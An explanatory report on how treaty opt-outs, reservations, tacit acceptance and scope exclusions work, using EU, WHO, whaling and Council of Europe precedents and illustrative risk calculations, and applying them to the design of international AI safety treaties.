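Suppose that ten developers, each in a different country, train advanced AI models. Nine of their governments want a strict rule, and the tenth will join only if its developer is exempt. A developer that follows the strict rule has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, while the exempt developer has a 2 per cent chance. All ten governments would accept a weaker rule, under which each developer would have a 0.3 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that events at one developer do not change the odds at another.

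The chance that at least one developer causes a disaster is 1 minus the chance that all ten get through the year safely:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, with an exempt developer at 2% | 1 − (0.9999⁹ × 0.98) | about 2.1% |
| Weak rule for all ten | 1 − 0.997¹⁰ | about 3.0% |
| Strict rule, with an exempt developer at 5% | 1 − (0.9999⁹ × 0.95) | about 5.1% |

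The opt-out is safer than the weak rule only if the exempt developer's risk is below about 2.9 per cent, so it is safer at 2 per cent but not at 5 per cent. With the opt-out and a 2 per cent risk, the nine insiders together add less than 0.1 percentage points to the total, so making their rule stricter would barely reduce it. If the tenth government accepted conditions that cut its developer's risk from 2 to 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

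This comparison assumes that the tenth government can block the strict rule, as in a negotiation that requires everyone's consent. If the other nine can adopt the rule without the tenth, refusing the opt-out leaves the total at 2.1 per cent, the same as granting it. The nine would then have a reason to grant the opt-out only if they got something in return, such as incident reports or access for inspectors.

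The most serious omission is that the example holds every developer's risk constant. While the nine hold back, the exempt developer could take the lead by training larger models, and its risk might increase as its models became more powerful. Other governments might also leave the treaty to let their developers catch up. If one of the nine left and its developer became as dangerous as the exempt one, the total risk would rise to about 4.0 per cent, which is higher than under the weak rule. With these numbers, the opt-out loses its advantage once the chance of one such departure exceeds about 45 per cent. Helfer argues that states invest less when they expect their partners to quit, which gives some support to this worry. But that argument concerns treaties in general, and nobody has yet observed how governments behave under a binding international cap on AI training.

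Real risks would not be independent either, because developers use similar methods and a thief could steal a model from one country and misuse it in another. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a disaster precisely enough to distinguish 2.1 per cent from 3.0 per cent. The calculation still shows that the decision depends on how dangerous the exempt developer is and whether the others will stay. It also shows that even the better choice may be bad. If the risks never changed, the strict rule with an opt-out would carry a 19 per cent chance of disaster over ten years.

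### Which duties can bear an outsider

Drafters can decide whether to allow opt-outs from each duty separately, by asking whether the other members would still be better off following it if one important state or developer did not. Koremenos and Hong contrast child labour with nuclear weapons. If one country bans work by children under 18 and another bans it only under 15, both still prefer the treaty to having no treaty. But if two nuclear rivals promise only to "reduce" their missiles, the one that reduces more may end up worse off than it would have been without an agreement.

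Coffee-exporting countries had a similar problem when they tried to raise prices by limiting supply. Extra sales by one exporter could lower the price for all, and many attempts failed before the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. States seem to recognise this when they write treaties. They made substantive reservations to only two of the 60 agreements in the sample that depended on this kind of exact coordination, although the effect was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors.

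The same test gives different answers for different AI duties:

| Duty | What happens if one developer stays outside | Allow an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents | Members still learn from one another's reports | Usually |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Labels still identify the members' content, though people may trust unlabelled content too much | Usually |
| Testing models before release | Members release their models later, and the outsider may release a dangerous one | Only if the outsider's models are far behind the most capable |
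| A cap on the most dangerous training | The outsider can take the lead and could cause a disaster alone | No |

Whether a treaty should allow opt-outs from a duty can depend on whether other duties rely on it. Incident reports are useful even when some are missing. But if members use reports of computing power to check that everyone is observing a cap, a state exempt from reporting could exceed the cap unnoticed. The treaty should then forbid opt-outs from both the reporting duty and the cap.

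A state can still refuse to join a treaty that forbids opting out of its cap. The members can delay the cap until enough of the important states have ratified, so that they don't restrain themselves while a major rival carries on. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications before it could take effect, from states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. Two-thirds would be too low for an AI cap, because a single developer with much less than a third of the world's computing power might be able to train a dangerous model, whereas the ozone layer still benefited when most countries reduced their emissions.

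An AI treaty might delay its cap on training until every state with a developer capable of exceeding it has ratified. This would give each of those states a veto, and the cap might never take effect. Drafters can limit the damage by putting reporting and labelling in a separate agreement, which willing states could apply at once.

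## Choosing the legal form of an opt-out

Drafters who allow members to opt out of a duty have to choose a legal form for the opt-out. They can let states make reservations, offer a choice in the treaty itself, let members object to later changes, grant a permanent exemption in a protocol, or narrow the scope of the rules. These forms may all give an exempt state the same freedom on the day the treaty takes effect, but they differ in what happens when another government objects or the rules change, and in how many states count as having accepted the duty.

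### Reservations

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state can make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty unless the treaty forbids reservations, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If drafters leave reservations out of the text, they therefore allow any that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

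Until the middle of the twentieth century, a state could join a treaty with a reservation only if every other contracting state accepted it (Takó 2023, *Clauses Providing Possibility of Choice in International Treaties*). The International Court of Justice (ICJ) relaxed this rule in its 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention. It considered complete uniformity almost impossible with a large membership, and allowed reservations that respected the treaty's object and purpose.

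The UN's International Law Commission tried to define that limit in a guide it completed in 2011. Under the guide, a reservation is not allowed if it affects an essential element of the treaty and so impairs the treaty's reason for existing. Suppose an AI treaty exists to prevent uncontrolled training of dangerous models. A state could make a reservation to the article on labelling, but not one that exempted its largest laboratory from the cap on training. A reservation refusing foreign inspections of that laboratory is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the cap could work without them. The drafters should therefore name the articles they regard as essential.

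Other states have twelve months from learning of the reservation to object, or until they join the treaty, if that is later. Under Article 20, a state that does not object in time is treated as having accepted the reservation. But an objection often has little effect. If Sudland excludes inspections and Norland objects, the treaty still applies between them unless Norland clearly says otherwise, and under Article 21 the inspection article does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. Sudland therefore owes Norland no inspections, just as if Norland had accepted. Norland can refuse to let the treaty apply between them, but this would also release Sudland from every other duty it owes Norland under the treaty.

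Under an exception in Article 20, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if the treaty has few negotiating states and its purpose shows that each agreed to be bound only if all the others applied the whole treaty. A treaty among the few countries with the most advanced AI developers might qualify, but its drafters would be wise to state the requirement in the treaty itself.

The Vienna Convention does not settle what happens to a state whose reservation fails the test. The state might be bound by the whole treaty without the reservation, or it might not be a party at all. This question arose after Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, then rejoined in 1998 with a reservation excluding complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. In 1999 the Committee declared the reservation invalid and agreed to consider a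 complaint from Rawle Kennedy, one of those prisoners. Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol again the next year, which ended the right to complain for everyone in the country.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already disputed the Committee's claim that it could hold a state to a treaty while disregarding the state's reservation. The International Law Commission's guide takes a middle position, under which the state remains bound without the reservation unless it has shown that it did not intend to be. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by naming a body to rule on reservations before a state's membership takes effect.

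A reservation can also raise problems in domestic courts. The United States often attaches reservations, understandings and declarations when it ratifies treaties. Chung, in *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations*, reports that some officials feared courts might not enforce them, leaving the country with commitments it had not meant to make. Their concern grew around *Bond v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

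### Opt-out and opt-in declarations

Drafters can keep more control by writing the permitted choices into the treaty. An opt-out clause binds a state to certain provisions unless the state declares within a set time that it does not accept them. An opt-in clause binds only the states that declare that they accept them.

Under the opt-out clause in the 1973 London convention on pollution from ships, a state could join and reject any of three optional annexes, but had to accept every other annex in full. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has an opt-in clause, Article 41, under which the Human Rights Committee can hear one state's complaint against another only if both states have accepted its power to do so. Drafters can also put an optional duty in a separate protocol. Department of Justice Canada describes the optional protocols to human-rights treaties as treaties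 in their own right, which are usually open to states that have joined the main treaty.

If a treaty has no rule on partial participation, a state can make reservations but, as Takó points out, cannot choose among provisions without the other states' agreement. Article 17 of the Vienna Convention also requires a state to make its choice clear. When governments tried to join the 1980 convention on inhumane weapons without saying which of its protocols they accepted, the UN Secretary-General postponed their accession until they did.

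Lawyers disagree about whether an opt-out declaration is a reservation. Takó treats the two as distinct. The International Law Commission (2000) concluded that a declaration a state makes on joining a treaty, under a clause that lets it exclude provisions, is a reservation whatever the treaty calls it. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has long maintained the opposite. It has refused ratifications with reservations since the 1920s, including one from Belize in 1989, because representatives of workers and employers help adopt its conventions and governments alone should not be able to change them. Yet some ILO conventions let a state exclude whole parts by declaration. The Commission replied that these conventions are still treaties between states, and that such declarations have the same effect as reservations.

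The dispute over whether an opt-out is a reservation makes little difference to who can object, because the other members accepted the opt-out clause when they joined and so cannot object when a state uses it. But calling an opt-out a reservation could cause confusion in a treaty that bans reservations and contains an opt-out clause, as the statute of the International Criminal Court did. Drafters of such a treaty should say expressly that the clause is an exception to the ban.

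Drafters should also write that members may make *only* the listed exclusions. The International Law Commission noted that a list of permitted reservations does not by itself prohibit others, though any others would still have to be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Choice clauses can fail when members choose differently. *Mismatched Commitments*, by Peat, Hailes and Zhao, examines this problem for a proposed treaty on disputes between foreign investors and governments, and works through six situations in which two states have chosen different options. If an AI treaty made incident reporting, inspections, licensing and labelling separately optional, each member could have any of 16 sets of duties. Where only one of two members has accepted inspections, the treaty must specify whether the other may still send inspectors to it. A sensible rule would apply each optional duty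 only between states that have both accepted it, except where the duty benefits everyone, as a limit on training does.

Other states can also use an opt-out against the state that made it. France had accepted the jurisdiction of the ICJ except for matters that France itself considered domestic. When it sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway invoked the same exception, and in 1957 the Court dismissed the case. A government that excludes any AI dispute it considers a matter of national security should expect another state to invoke that exclusion when accused of stealing a model.

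### How the default changes what states choose

Legally, a state that opts in to a duty and a state that declines to opt out have accepted the same thing. If governments simply weighed costs and benefits, the choice of form should not much affect how many accept. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, tested this with a database of multilateral treaties. She compared treaties that offered their members the same commitment, which was to let the ICJ decide disputes about the treaty, but presented it in different ways:

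| How the treaty presents ICJ jurisdiction | Average share of parties that accept it |
|---|---|
| Included in the treaty, with no opt-out clause, though states can make a reservation | 95% |
| Included in the treaty, with an express right to opt out | 80% |
| Not included unless a state opts in | 5% |

The UN climate convention is one of the opt-in treaties. Only the Netherlands had opted in when Hyvarinen summarised the study in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*.

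Galbraith also compared ways of offering optional supervision under human-rights treaties. A state can accept complaints from individuals through an opt-in clause in the main treaty or by joining an optional protocol, with much the same legal result. On average, states joined the protocols at much higher rates than they accepted the opt-in clauses. Galbraith attributes this to a separate document being more noticeable. Governments have to decide what to do about it, and campaigners can ask them why they have not signed, whereas a clause near the end of a long treaty is easy to ignore.

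She draws on behavioural economics to explain the larger difference. People tend to keep the default option, and officials may share this tendency or expect voters to have it. A more ordinary explanation is that opting in may require a cabinet decision or a parliamentary vote, while keeping the default requires neither.

The study was observational, so the form of each clause was not randomly assigned. Negotiators probably choose an opt-in clause when they know that many governments dislike the commitment, so some of the gap between 80 and 5 per cent reflects differences between the treaties rather than the default. Hyvarinen says the evidence still points strongly to an effect of form after accounting for other factors. The percentages also cover only states that joined, so they can't show whether others stayed out because they disliked the default.

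If an AI treaty had 60 parties and offered an optional duty to admit foreign investigators after a serious incident, Galbraith's averages would imply that 3 parties would accept it under an opt-in clause and 48 under an opt-out clause. Even if the form of the clause explained only a third of that difference, the opt-out version would add 15 parties. The real effect could be smaller, because accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction demands nothing of a state until another state sues it, while a state that must admit investigators to its laboratories has good reason to read the clause carefully. The default probably matters most for technical duties that are easy to fulfill.

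Galbraith advises negotiators who want a robust treaty to use opt-out clauses or rely on ordinary reservations instead of opt-in clauses, with an optional protocol as the fallback. *Normative Aspects of Nudging in the International Sphere* classes treaty opt-outs as a kind of "nudge", a way of steering choices, and notes that the ethics of nudging is disputed. One concern is fairness, since a small foreign ministry could commit its country to a duty because nobody there had time to study the clause. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring each state to confirm in its ratification that it has considered the opt-out.

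### Objecting to a new rule by a deadline

AI rules will need frequent updates. If a treaty lists the dangerous capabilities developers must test for, the list may be out of date within a year, well before most parliaments could ratify an amendment. Tacit acceptance solves this by applying the opt-out default to each change, so that a new rule binds every member that doesn't object by a deadline.

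The International Health Regulations, which govern how states detect and report disease outbreaks, work this way. Under Article 22 of the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), new regulations bind all members after due notice, except those that reject them or make reservations in time. In June 2024 the WHO's assembly adopted amendments that included a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and most had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or make reservations.

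The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. It had already given notice that it was leaving the WHO, but it would still have been bound by the new text if it had not rejected it. The US health department argued that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, although the regulations define WHO recommendations as non-binding advice. The amendments took effect for most other states in September 2025, while the United States remained under the older version.

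No other government could contest the American rejection. A reservation to the regulations is less secure, because if a third of the other states object, the WHO's assembly can refuse it by majority vote. A government that dislikes one paragraph is therefore legally safer rejecting the whole package. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting members reject individual items in an update and barring challenges to those rejections.

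Repeated objections leave different members under different versions of the rules. In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to shorten the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10. Four states, including the Netherlands and New Zealand, rejected that change, so they had until March 2026 to decide about the 2024 amendments. With AI the gap could become dangerous, because a state that objected to every update would eventually be testing its models for capabilities on a list that the other members had replaced years before.

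Drafters can instead let a large enough group of objectors block an amendment for every party. Under the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, an amendment to an annex fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. An AI treaty might use shares of computing power in place of tonnage. That would keep a single set of rules for all parties, but a few states with most of the world's data centres could block any update.

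### Standing opt-outs by protocol

All these forms require a state to act when it joins or when the rules change. A standing opt-out covers a whole area of law, including future rules. Ireland and Denmark each have one for EU law on justice and policing, in protocols attached to the EU treaties.

Both protocols affect the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act regulates products under the EU's powers over its internal market, and neither country has an exemption from that. Some of its rules on policing, however, rest on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the protection of personal data. Recitals 40 and 41, two of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, list the rules that the protocols affect:

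- the ban on using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- the ban on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions, as far as it concerns police and criminal-justice cooperation;
- the restrictions on live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places; and
- the authorisation that police need before they use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images.

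The rules do not bind Denmark when its authorities process personal data for police or criminal-justice cooperation. Ireland's exemption is narrower because it applies only where Ireland is also not bound by the EU rules on the form of cooperation involved. Ireland's protocol allows it to join such measures one at a time, and each time it may lose part of its exemption from the AI Act.

Other governments cannot object, since they accepted the protocols when they ratified the EU treaties. The rest of the Act still applies in both countries, so a Danish company that sells software for screening job applicants has the same duties as a German one. Even within the exempt area, the recitals free the authorities only from the limits on *using* systems that predict crime or categorise people. The Act separately bans suppliers from putting such systems on the market for those purposes, so the Danish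 police appear to be free to use these systems even though suppliers may not lawfully sell them to the police.

With this form, the legal basis of a new rule determines who must follow it. If the EU had been able to adopt its limits on police facial recognition as internal-market rules, they would have bound Ireland and Denmark. Governments that disagree about a rule therefore have a reason to argue about its legal basis instead. The recitals do not settle such arguments because they only describe the exemption, which comes from the protocols.

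A standing opt-out for "military AI" would be a risky concession in a safety treaty, because the other members would be granting an exemption from future rules without knowing how important those rules would be. They could instead limit the exemption to named articles and require the exempt state to ask again before any more are added.

### Limits of scope

Drafters can also exempt an activity by leaving it outside the rules. Nobody has to apply for such an exemption, and usually no register records who benefits from it. Companies as well as states can use it, so it matters more to developers than any of the treaty forms.

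Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. Because the use must be exclusive, a targeting system built for an army is outside the Act but comes within it if a police force adopts the system for ordinary law enforcement. A developer that sells one system to both an army and a bank must comply with the Act for that system. Other law, including the law of armed conflict, still governs the excluded uses, but the Act gives EU regulators no right to know how many such systems exist.

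The Act partly exempts developers of open-source models from its requirements. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for firms that build on a general-purpose model, provided they release the model under a free licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply if the model presents "systemic risk", the Act's term for serious, large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

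The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) used in training:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
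| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A developer whose model falls below the EU's threshold is exempt by default from the additional duties on systemic risk. If it trains a model that meets the threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the duties apply unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not present such risks. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold by designating it as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own thresholds.

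A threshold is easy to administer, but a developer can plan its training to stay just below it. It can also become outdated, because as training methods improve, developers can build more capable exempt models with the same number of operations. The Commission can designate smaller models, which is a useful safeguard, but it has to find out about them first. Drafters should therefore set the reporting threshold well below the threshold for the costly duties.

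### The Council of Europe convention as a worked example

The Council of Europe's AI convention combines several of these forms. Some governments wanted it to cover private companies fully, and others hardly at all. Article 3 resolves this disagreement by having each party declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A party can change its declaration at any time.

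Parties choose between two ways of meeting a duty, and neither is a complete opt-out. The choice has no default, because every party has to make a declaration. This avoids the problem Galbraith found with opt-in clauses, since a government can't leave companies out by doing nothing. The weakness is that "other appropriate measures" might mean a detailed statute like the AI Act, which the EU named in its declaration, or a few existing consumer laws. Other parties can't veto a weak declaration, though they could criticise it when they meet.

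Article 3 treats national security and defence differently. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, so a government can opt out without telling anyone, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention's scope, without these conditions. A government that wants to avoid questions about a surveillance system therefore has a reason to describe it as defence.

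The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most important gap for AI safety, because some of the most serious risks could arise while a developer is training a model or using it internally.

The convention permits one reservation, under Articles 33 and 34. A federal state can limit its obligations to fit the constitutional division of powers between its central government and its states or provinces, but the convention must still apply to the central government. The text prohibits all other reservations, so Article 19 of the Vienna Convention bars states from making them. Amendments cannot be accepted tacitly. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any party can veto it.

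Suppose Norland ratifies the convention, and its leading laboratory trains a powerful model under the research exclusion. The laboratory then supplies one version to the army, which is a defence matter, and another to the intelligence service, which the government treats as national security. It sells a third version to the public under whatever "other appropriate measures" Norland has declared. Norland has made no reservation and appears in the treaty database as a full party, yet the convention's detailed obligations may not apply to any of the laboratory's main activities. Anyone judging a treaty's coverage has to consider its scope limits and the choices it gives parties, as well as their reservations.

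None of these clauses has legal effect yet, because the convention is not in force as of December 2026. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, and in October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. Even if four more signatories had ratified it that month, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

Some of the delay is probably routine, but Portfolio also suggests a political reason. Entry into force would set up a Conference of the Parties, which could not impose penalties but would interpret the text, monitor how members apply it and perhaps develop common expectations. A government might be content with the convention's flexible wording but worry about how the Conference would interpret it, especially if its competitors had not joined. If so, generous opt-outs are not always enough to persuade states to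 join, because governments also consider who will interpret them.

### The forms compared

| Form | Who decides | What remains binding | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The state, when it joins; others can object, usually with little effect | The rest of the treaty | The state withdraws it |
| Opt-out declaration | The state, under a clause that all members accepted | Every provision the state did not exclude | The state withdraws it, or the clause sets a limit |
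| Opt-in clause or optional protocol that a state has not accepted | The state, by doing nothing | The main treaty without the optional duty | The state accepts the duty |
| Objection under tacit acceptance | The state, before the deadline | The older version of the rules | The state withdraws its objection |
| Standing opt-out by protocol | All members, when they ratify the protocol | All rules outside the exempt area | The state gives it up as the protocol allows, or all members amend it |
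| Exclusion from scope | The drafters; in practice also the government or company that classifies the activity | Other law | The use changes, or lawmakers amend the rules |
| Size threshold | The drafters, and a regulator if it can designate smaller models | Rules that apply at every size | The developer or model passes the threshold, or lawmakers or regulators change it |

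## Judging whether an opt-out will last

Every form of opt-out can end lawfully, but the exempt state may never choose to end it. A government that grants an exemption to bring a reluctant state into an AI treaty usually hopes that the state will eventually give it up. Critics reply that exemptions become permanent because they make it comfortable to stay outside the rule. The best evidence comes from the European Union, where political scientists have catalogued exemptions dating back to the 1950s.

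### Which EU exemptions expired

*Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2014) traces exemptions in the EU treaties to two sources. Some arise when new countries join and either they or the existing members worry about costs. Others arise when the members revise the treaties and a government objects on principle to giving the EU more power. The accession exemptions have mostly expired, while those based on sovereignty have mostly remained.

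*Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration* follows the eight central and eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004. Seven started with six treaty exemptions each, and Slovenia with five. Four of the six were restrictions the older members had imposed, such as limits on the free movement of workers and exclusion from the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. The other two favoured the newcomers, letting them subsidise some industries and restrict foreign purchases of land. By 2013 only the exclusion from the euro and some of the land restrictions remained.

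Exemptions in ordinary EU legislation show a similar pattern. When Germany reunified in 1990, it had to apply EU law in the former East Germany at once, but it obtained 98 temporary exemptions. Duttle and colleagues found that most of them expired after five years. The share of EU laws in force with an exemption for at least one country was between 10 and 20 per cent until 1990, and between 5 and 10 per cent afterwards.

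By contrast, British, Danish and Irish exemptions from EU legislation have increased since the early 1990s, mainly in monetary policy, policing and justice. Political scientists call these "core state powers" because governments regard them as central to being a state. Part of the increase is automatic, since a country outside the euro is also exempt from most laws about the euro.

A temporary exemption can last a long time. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 and did not fully enter the Schengen area until 2025. The reason for an exemption can also change. The older members initially kept the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland out of the euro because these countries did not meet the conditions, but by 2013 all three had become reluctant to join. Judging whether an opt-out will last therefore requires knowing why the state still uses it, as well as why it was granted.

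The total number of exemptions in force is a poor guide to whether states are becoming more willing to take part. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023), in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, describe a recent consolidation, which they attribute partly to expiring accession exemptions and partly to Brexit. The British opt-outs disappeared because Britain left the EU, so their disappearance doesn't show that Britain had become more willing to take part.

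### Whether new rules reproduce old opt-outs

An opt-out may also spread to later rules. Winzen and Schimmelfennig (2015), in *The Choice for Differentiated Europe*, counted every occasion since the early 1990s on which a country could have obtained an exemption from one policy area in one treaty. When existing EU members revised the treaties or concluded new ones among themselves, they obtained exemptions on 73 of 1,654 occasions (4.4 per cent), and 69 of these concerned core state powers. Countries joining the EU received special terms, wanted or unwanted, on 88 of 420 occasions (21 per cent).

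In a statistical model of treaty revisions, a country with no exemption in a policy area had a 2.4 per cent chance of obtaining one when the area came up for negotiation, compared with 16.4 per cent for a country that already had one. Much of this difference probably reflects single decisions counted several times in the data. Britain and Denmark, for example, did not use the euro, so they had little reason to join the 2012 treaty that set up a rescue fund for the euro area. The model also uses the share of people who identify only with their nation as a rough measure of a country's reluctance, so an existing opt-out may partly reflect reluctance that this measure misses.

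Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2023), in *Cascading opt-outs?*, examined whether crises make opt-outs multiply. They estimated how many exemptions each policy would have had without a crisis and compared this with the actual number. The euro crisis led to major new treaties, and the number of exemptions rose above the estimate. In the migration crisis, EU members failed to agree on a thorough reform of asylum law, and the pattern of exemptions stayed the same. They conclude that new rules adopted in response to a crisis tend to reproduce and extend existing opt-outs, but that the crisis itself does not create them.

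Two later events suggest that this tendency has limits. Denmark stayed out of most of the EU's 2024 asylum reform, as the theory predicts, but Ireland opted in to most of it. In 2020 all 27 members, including those outside the euro, set up a recovery fund financed by joint borrowing. Schilin, a political scientist at Leiden University, treats their unity on this large fiscal step as a puzzle for the view that euro opt-outs reinforce themselves. One likely reason countries outside the euro took part is that they could receive money from the fund, whereas they had little to gain from rescuing a currency they didn't use.

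Another reason for an AI treaty to make an exempt state ask again before its exemption covers new duties is that each decision gives the state a chance to join, as Ireland did.

### Denmark's three referendums

Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992. That December the other members agreed that Denmark could stay out of EU defence cooperation and, as it developed, of supranational law on justice and policing. Denmark also announced that it would use its existing right to stay out of the single currency. Voters accepted the treaty on these terms in May 1993. Danish governments have since treated a referendum as necessary before giving up any of the three opt-outs, and have held one on each:

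| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Adopt the euro | 46.8% | 53.2% | Opt-out kept |
| December 2015 | Replace the justice opt-out with a right to join laws one at a time | 46.9% | 53.1% | Opt-out kept |
| June 2022 | End the defence opt-out | 66.9% | 33.1% | Opt-out ended after 29 years |

Most of the established parties campaigned for the proposal each time, so their support does not explain the different result in 2022. The obvious change was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine about three months before the vote, which made European defence urgent for people who had rarely thought about it.

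Denmark also gave up little control by ending its defence opt-out, because EU members decide unanimously whether to launch a military mission and each government decides whether to send its own troops. By contrast, adopting the euro would have meant giving up the krone, which would have been hard to reverse. The 2015 proposal would have let parliament join further justice laws without another referendum, and opponents warned that these could eventually include laws on immigration.

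Denmark could also get some of the benefits of membership without giving up its other opt-outs. It kept the krone stable by pegging it to the euro. One of the main arguments for a yes vote in the 2015 referendum was that Denmark would otherwise lose its place in Europol, the EU's police agency. After the no vote, the government negotiated a separate agreement that preserved much of the cooperation. Such agreements are often sensible, but they make an opt-out easier to keep. If an AI treaty gave an exempt state full access to shared incident data, that state would have one less reason to accept the duty to report incidents.

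We can't tell from a single referendum how much of the 2022 result came from the war and how much from the small loss of sovereignty involved. A proposal to adopt the euro might have failed that summer despite the war. But the vote does show that an opt-out can end after three decades, even when it concerns defence and ending it requires a national vote.

### Objections to the whaling moratorium

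Whaling offers a comparison outside the EU. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Under the convention, such changes bind every member that doesn't object in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did object in time, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

Norway suspended its commercial hunt in the late 1980s but has never withdrawn its objection, and it resumed hunting minke whales in 1993. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has also kept it, although it no longer hunts whales commercially. The two objections are the same age but have quite different practical effects, because only Norway has an industry that uses its exemption.

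Under American pressure, Japan withdrew its objection and stopped commercial whaling by 1988. Japan's fleet caught large quantities of fish in US waters, and US law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of countries that undermined whale conservation. The United States was already reserving more of those fishing grounds for its own boats, so its threat soon lost most of its force. Japan continued to catch whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Japan left the convention in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

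Iceland had not objected in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Several members objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

The governments of Norway, Japan and Iceland all wanted to keep whaling, and all three ended up free to do so. Someone judging by the legal texts in 1990 would have expected Norway to remain outside the moratorium, but Japan and Iceland to remain bound by it. Pressure on Japan ended openly commercial whaling there for three decades, but it did not change what the government wanted. An AI regime that forced a state to surrender an opt-out might later lose the state altogether.

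### Did the opt-out cause the exclusion?

Most states that ask for opt-outs already wanted to stay out. If they are still outside many years later, the reason may be that original wish rather than the opt-out clause, a difficulty researchers call a selection problem.

Suppose 20 states join an AI treaty. Five firmly oppose inspections and 15 are undecided. An opposed state has an 80 per cent chance of being outside the inspection system ten years later, whether through an opt-out, non-compliance or withdrawal, and an undecided state has a 10 per cent chance. In this invented example, the opt-out has no effect on these chances. Four opposed states and one undecided state take it:

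| Group | Members | Expected number outside after ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the opt-out | 4 opposed, 1 undecided | (4 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.1) = 3.3 | 66% |
| Did not take it | 1 opposed, 14 undecided | (1 × 0.8) + (14 × 0.1) = 2.2 | 15% |

A simple comparison would make the opt-out appear to raise the chance of lasting exclusion by 51 percentage points, even though it had no effect. An analyst could avoid this mistake by comparing opposed states only with other opposed states, if opposition could be measured well.

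Malang and Schraff (2024), in *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus*, tried to make this kind of comparison. They used 565 yearly observations of EU countries between 1994 and 2018, leaving out exemptions that countries received when they joined the EU. They matched each country that obtained a treaty opt-out in a given year with countries that did not obtain one that year but had the same opt-out record over the previous three years. They also matched on earlier support for integration and on 11 other characteristics, such as economic performance and trust in the EU.

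Public support was measured with a survey question on how fast people wanted the "building of Europe" to go, from 1 (standing still) to 7 (as fast as possible). After an opt-out, the average answer fell by 0.13 points relative to the matched countries, equivalent to 13 in every 100 people lowering their answer by one point. Political parties also became less favourable to the EU in their election manifestos, by about two-fifths of a standard deviation. Both effects were statistically significant for about two years. Later estimates were still negative but too uncertain to interpret.

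Malang and Schraff also tested the opposite theory, that public opinion works like a thermostat and people who get less integration than their neighbours start to want more. They found no sign of this in their data.

The matching deals fairly well with lasting differences between countries. Danes have long been more sceptical of the EU than Italians, and the method compares Denmark with countries where support was similar before the opt-out. But it can't remove the effect of other events that coincide with the opt-out. A bitter argument over a new treaty could lead a government to demand an opt-out and also turn voters against integration. Support would then fall after the opt-out even if the opt-out had no effect.

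The data have other weaknesses:

- The survey did not ask the question every year. About 30 per cent of the values were missing for older members and 45 per cent for newer ones. The researchers filled gaps of up to three years by estimation, although the effect they found lasted only two.
- When they used a more cautious method for the 15 older members, the effect was larger but less certain, and it faded sooner.
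- The measure of party positions can change only when a country holds an election.
- The definition of an opt-out is broad. Britain had nine years with a new one, Denmark eight and Sweden seven, but even Germany had one. Some concerned matters such as a 2006 convention on police cooperation, which few voters can have noticed.

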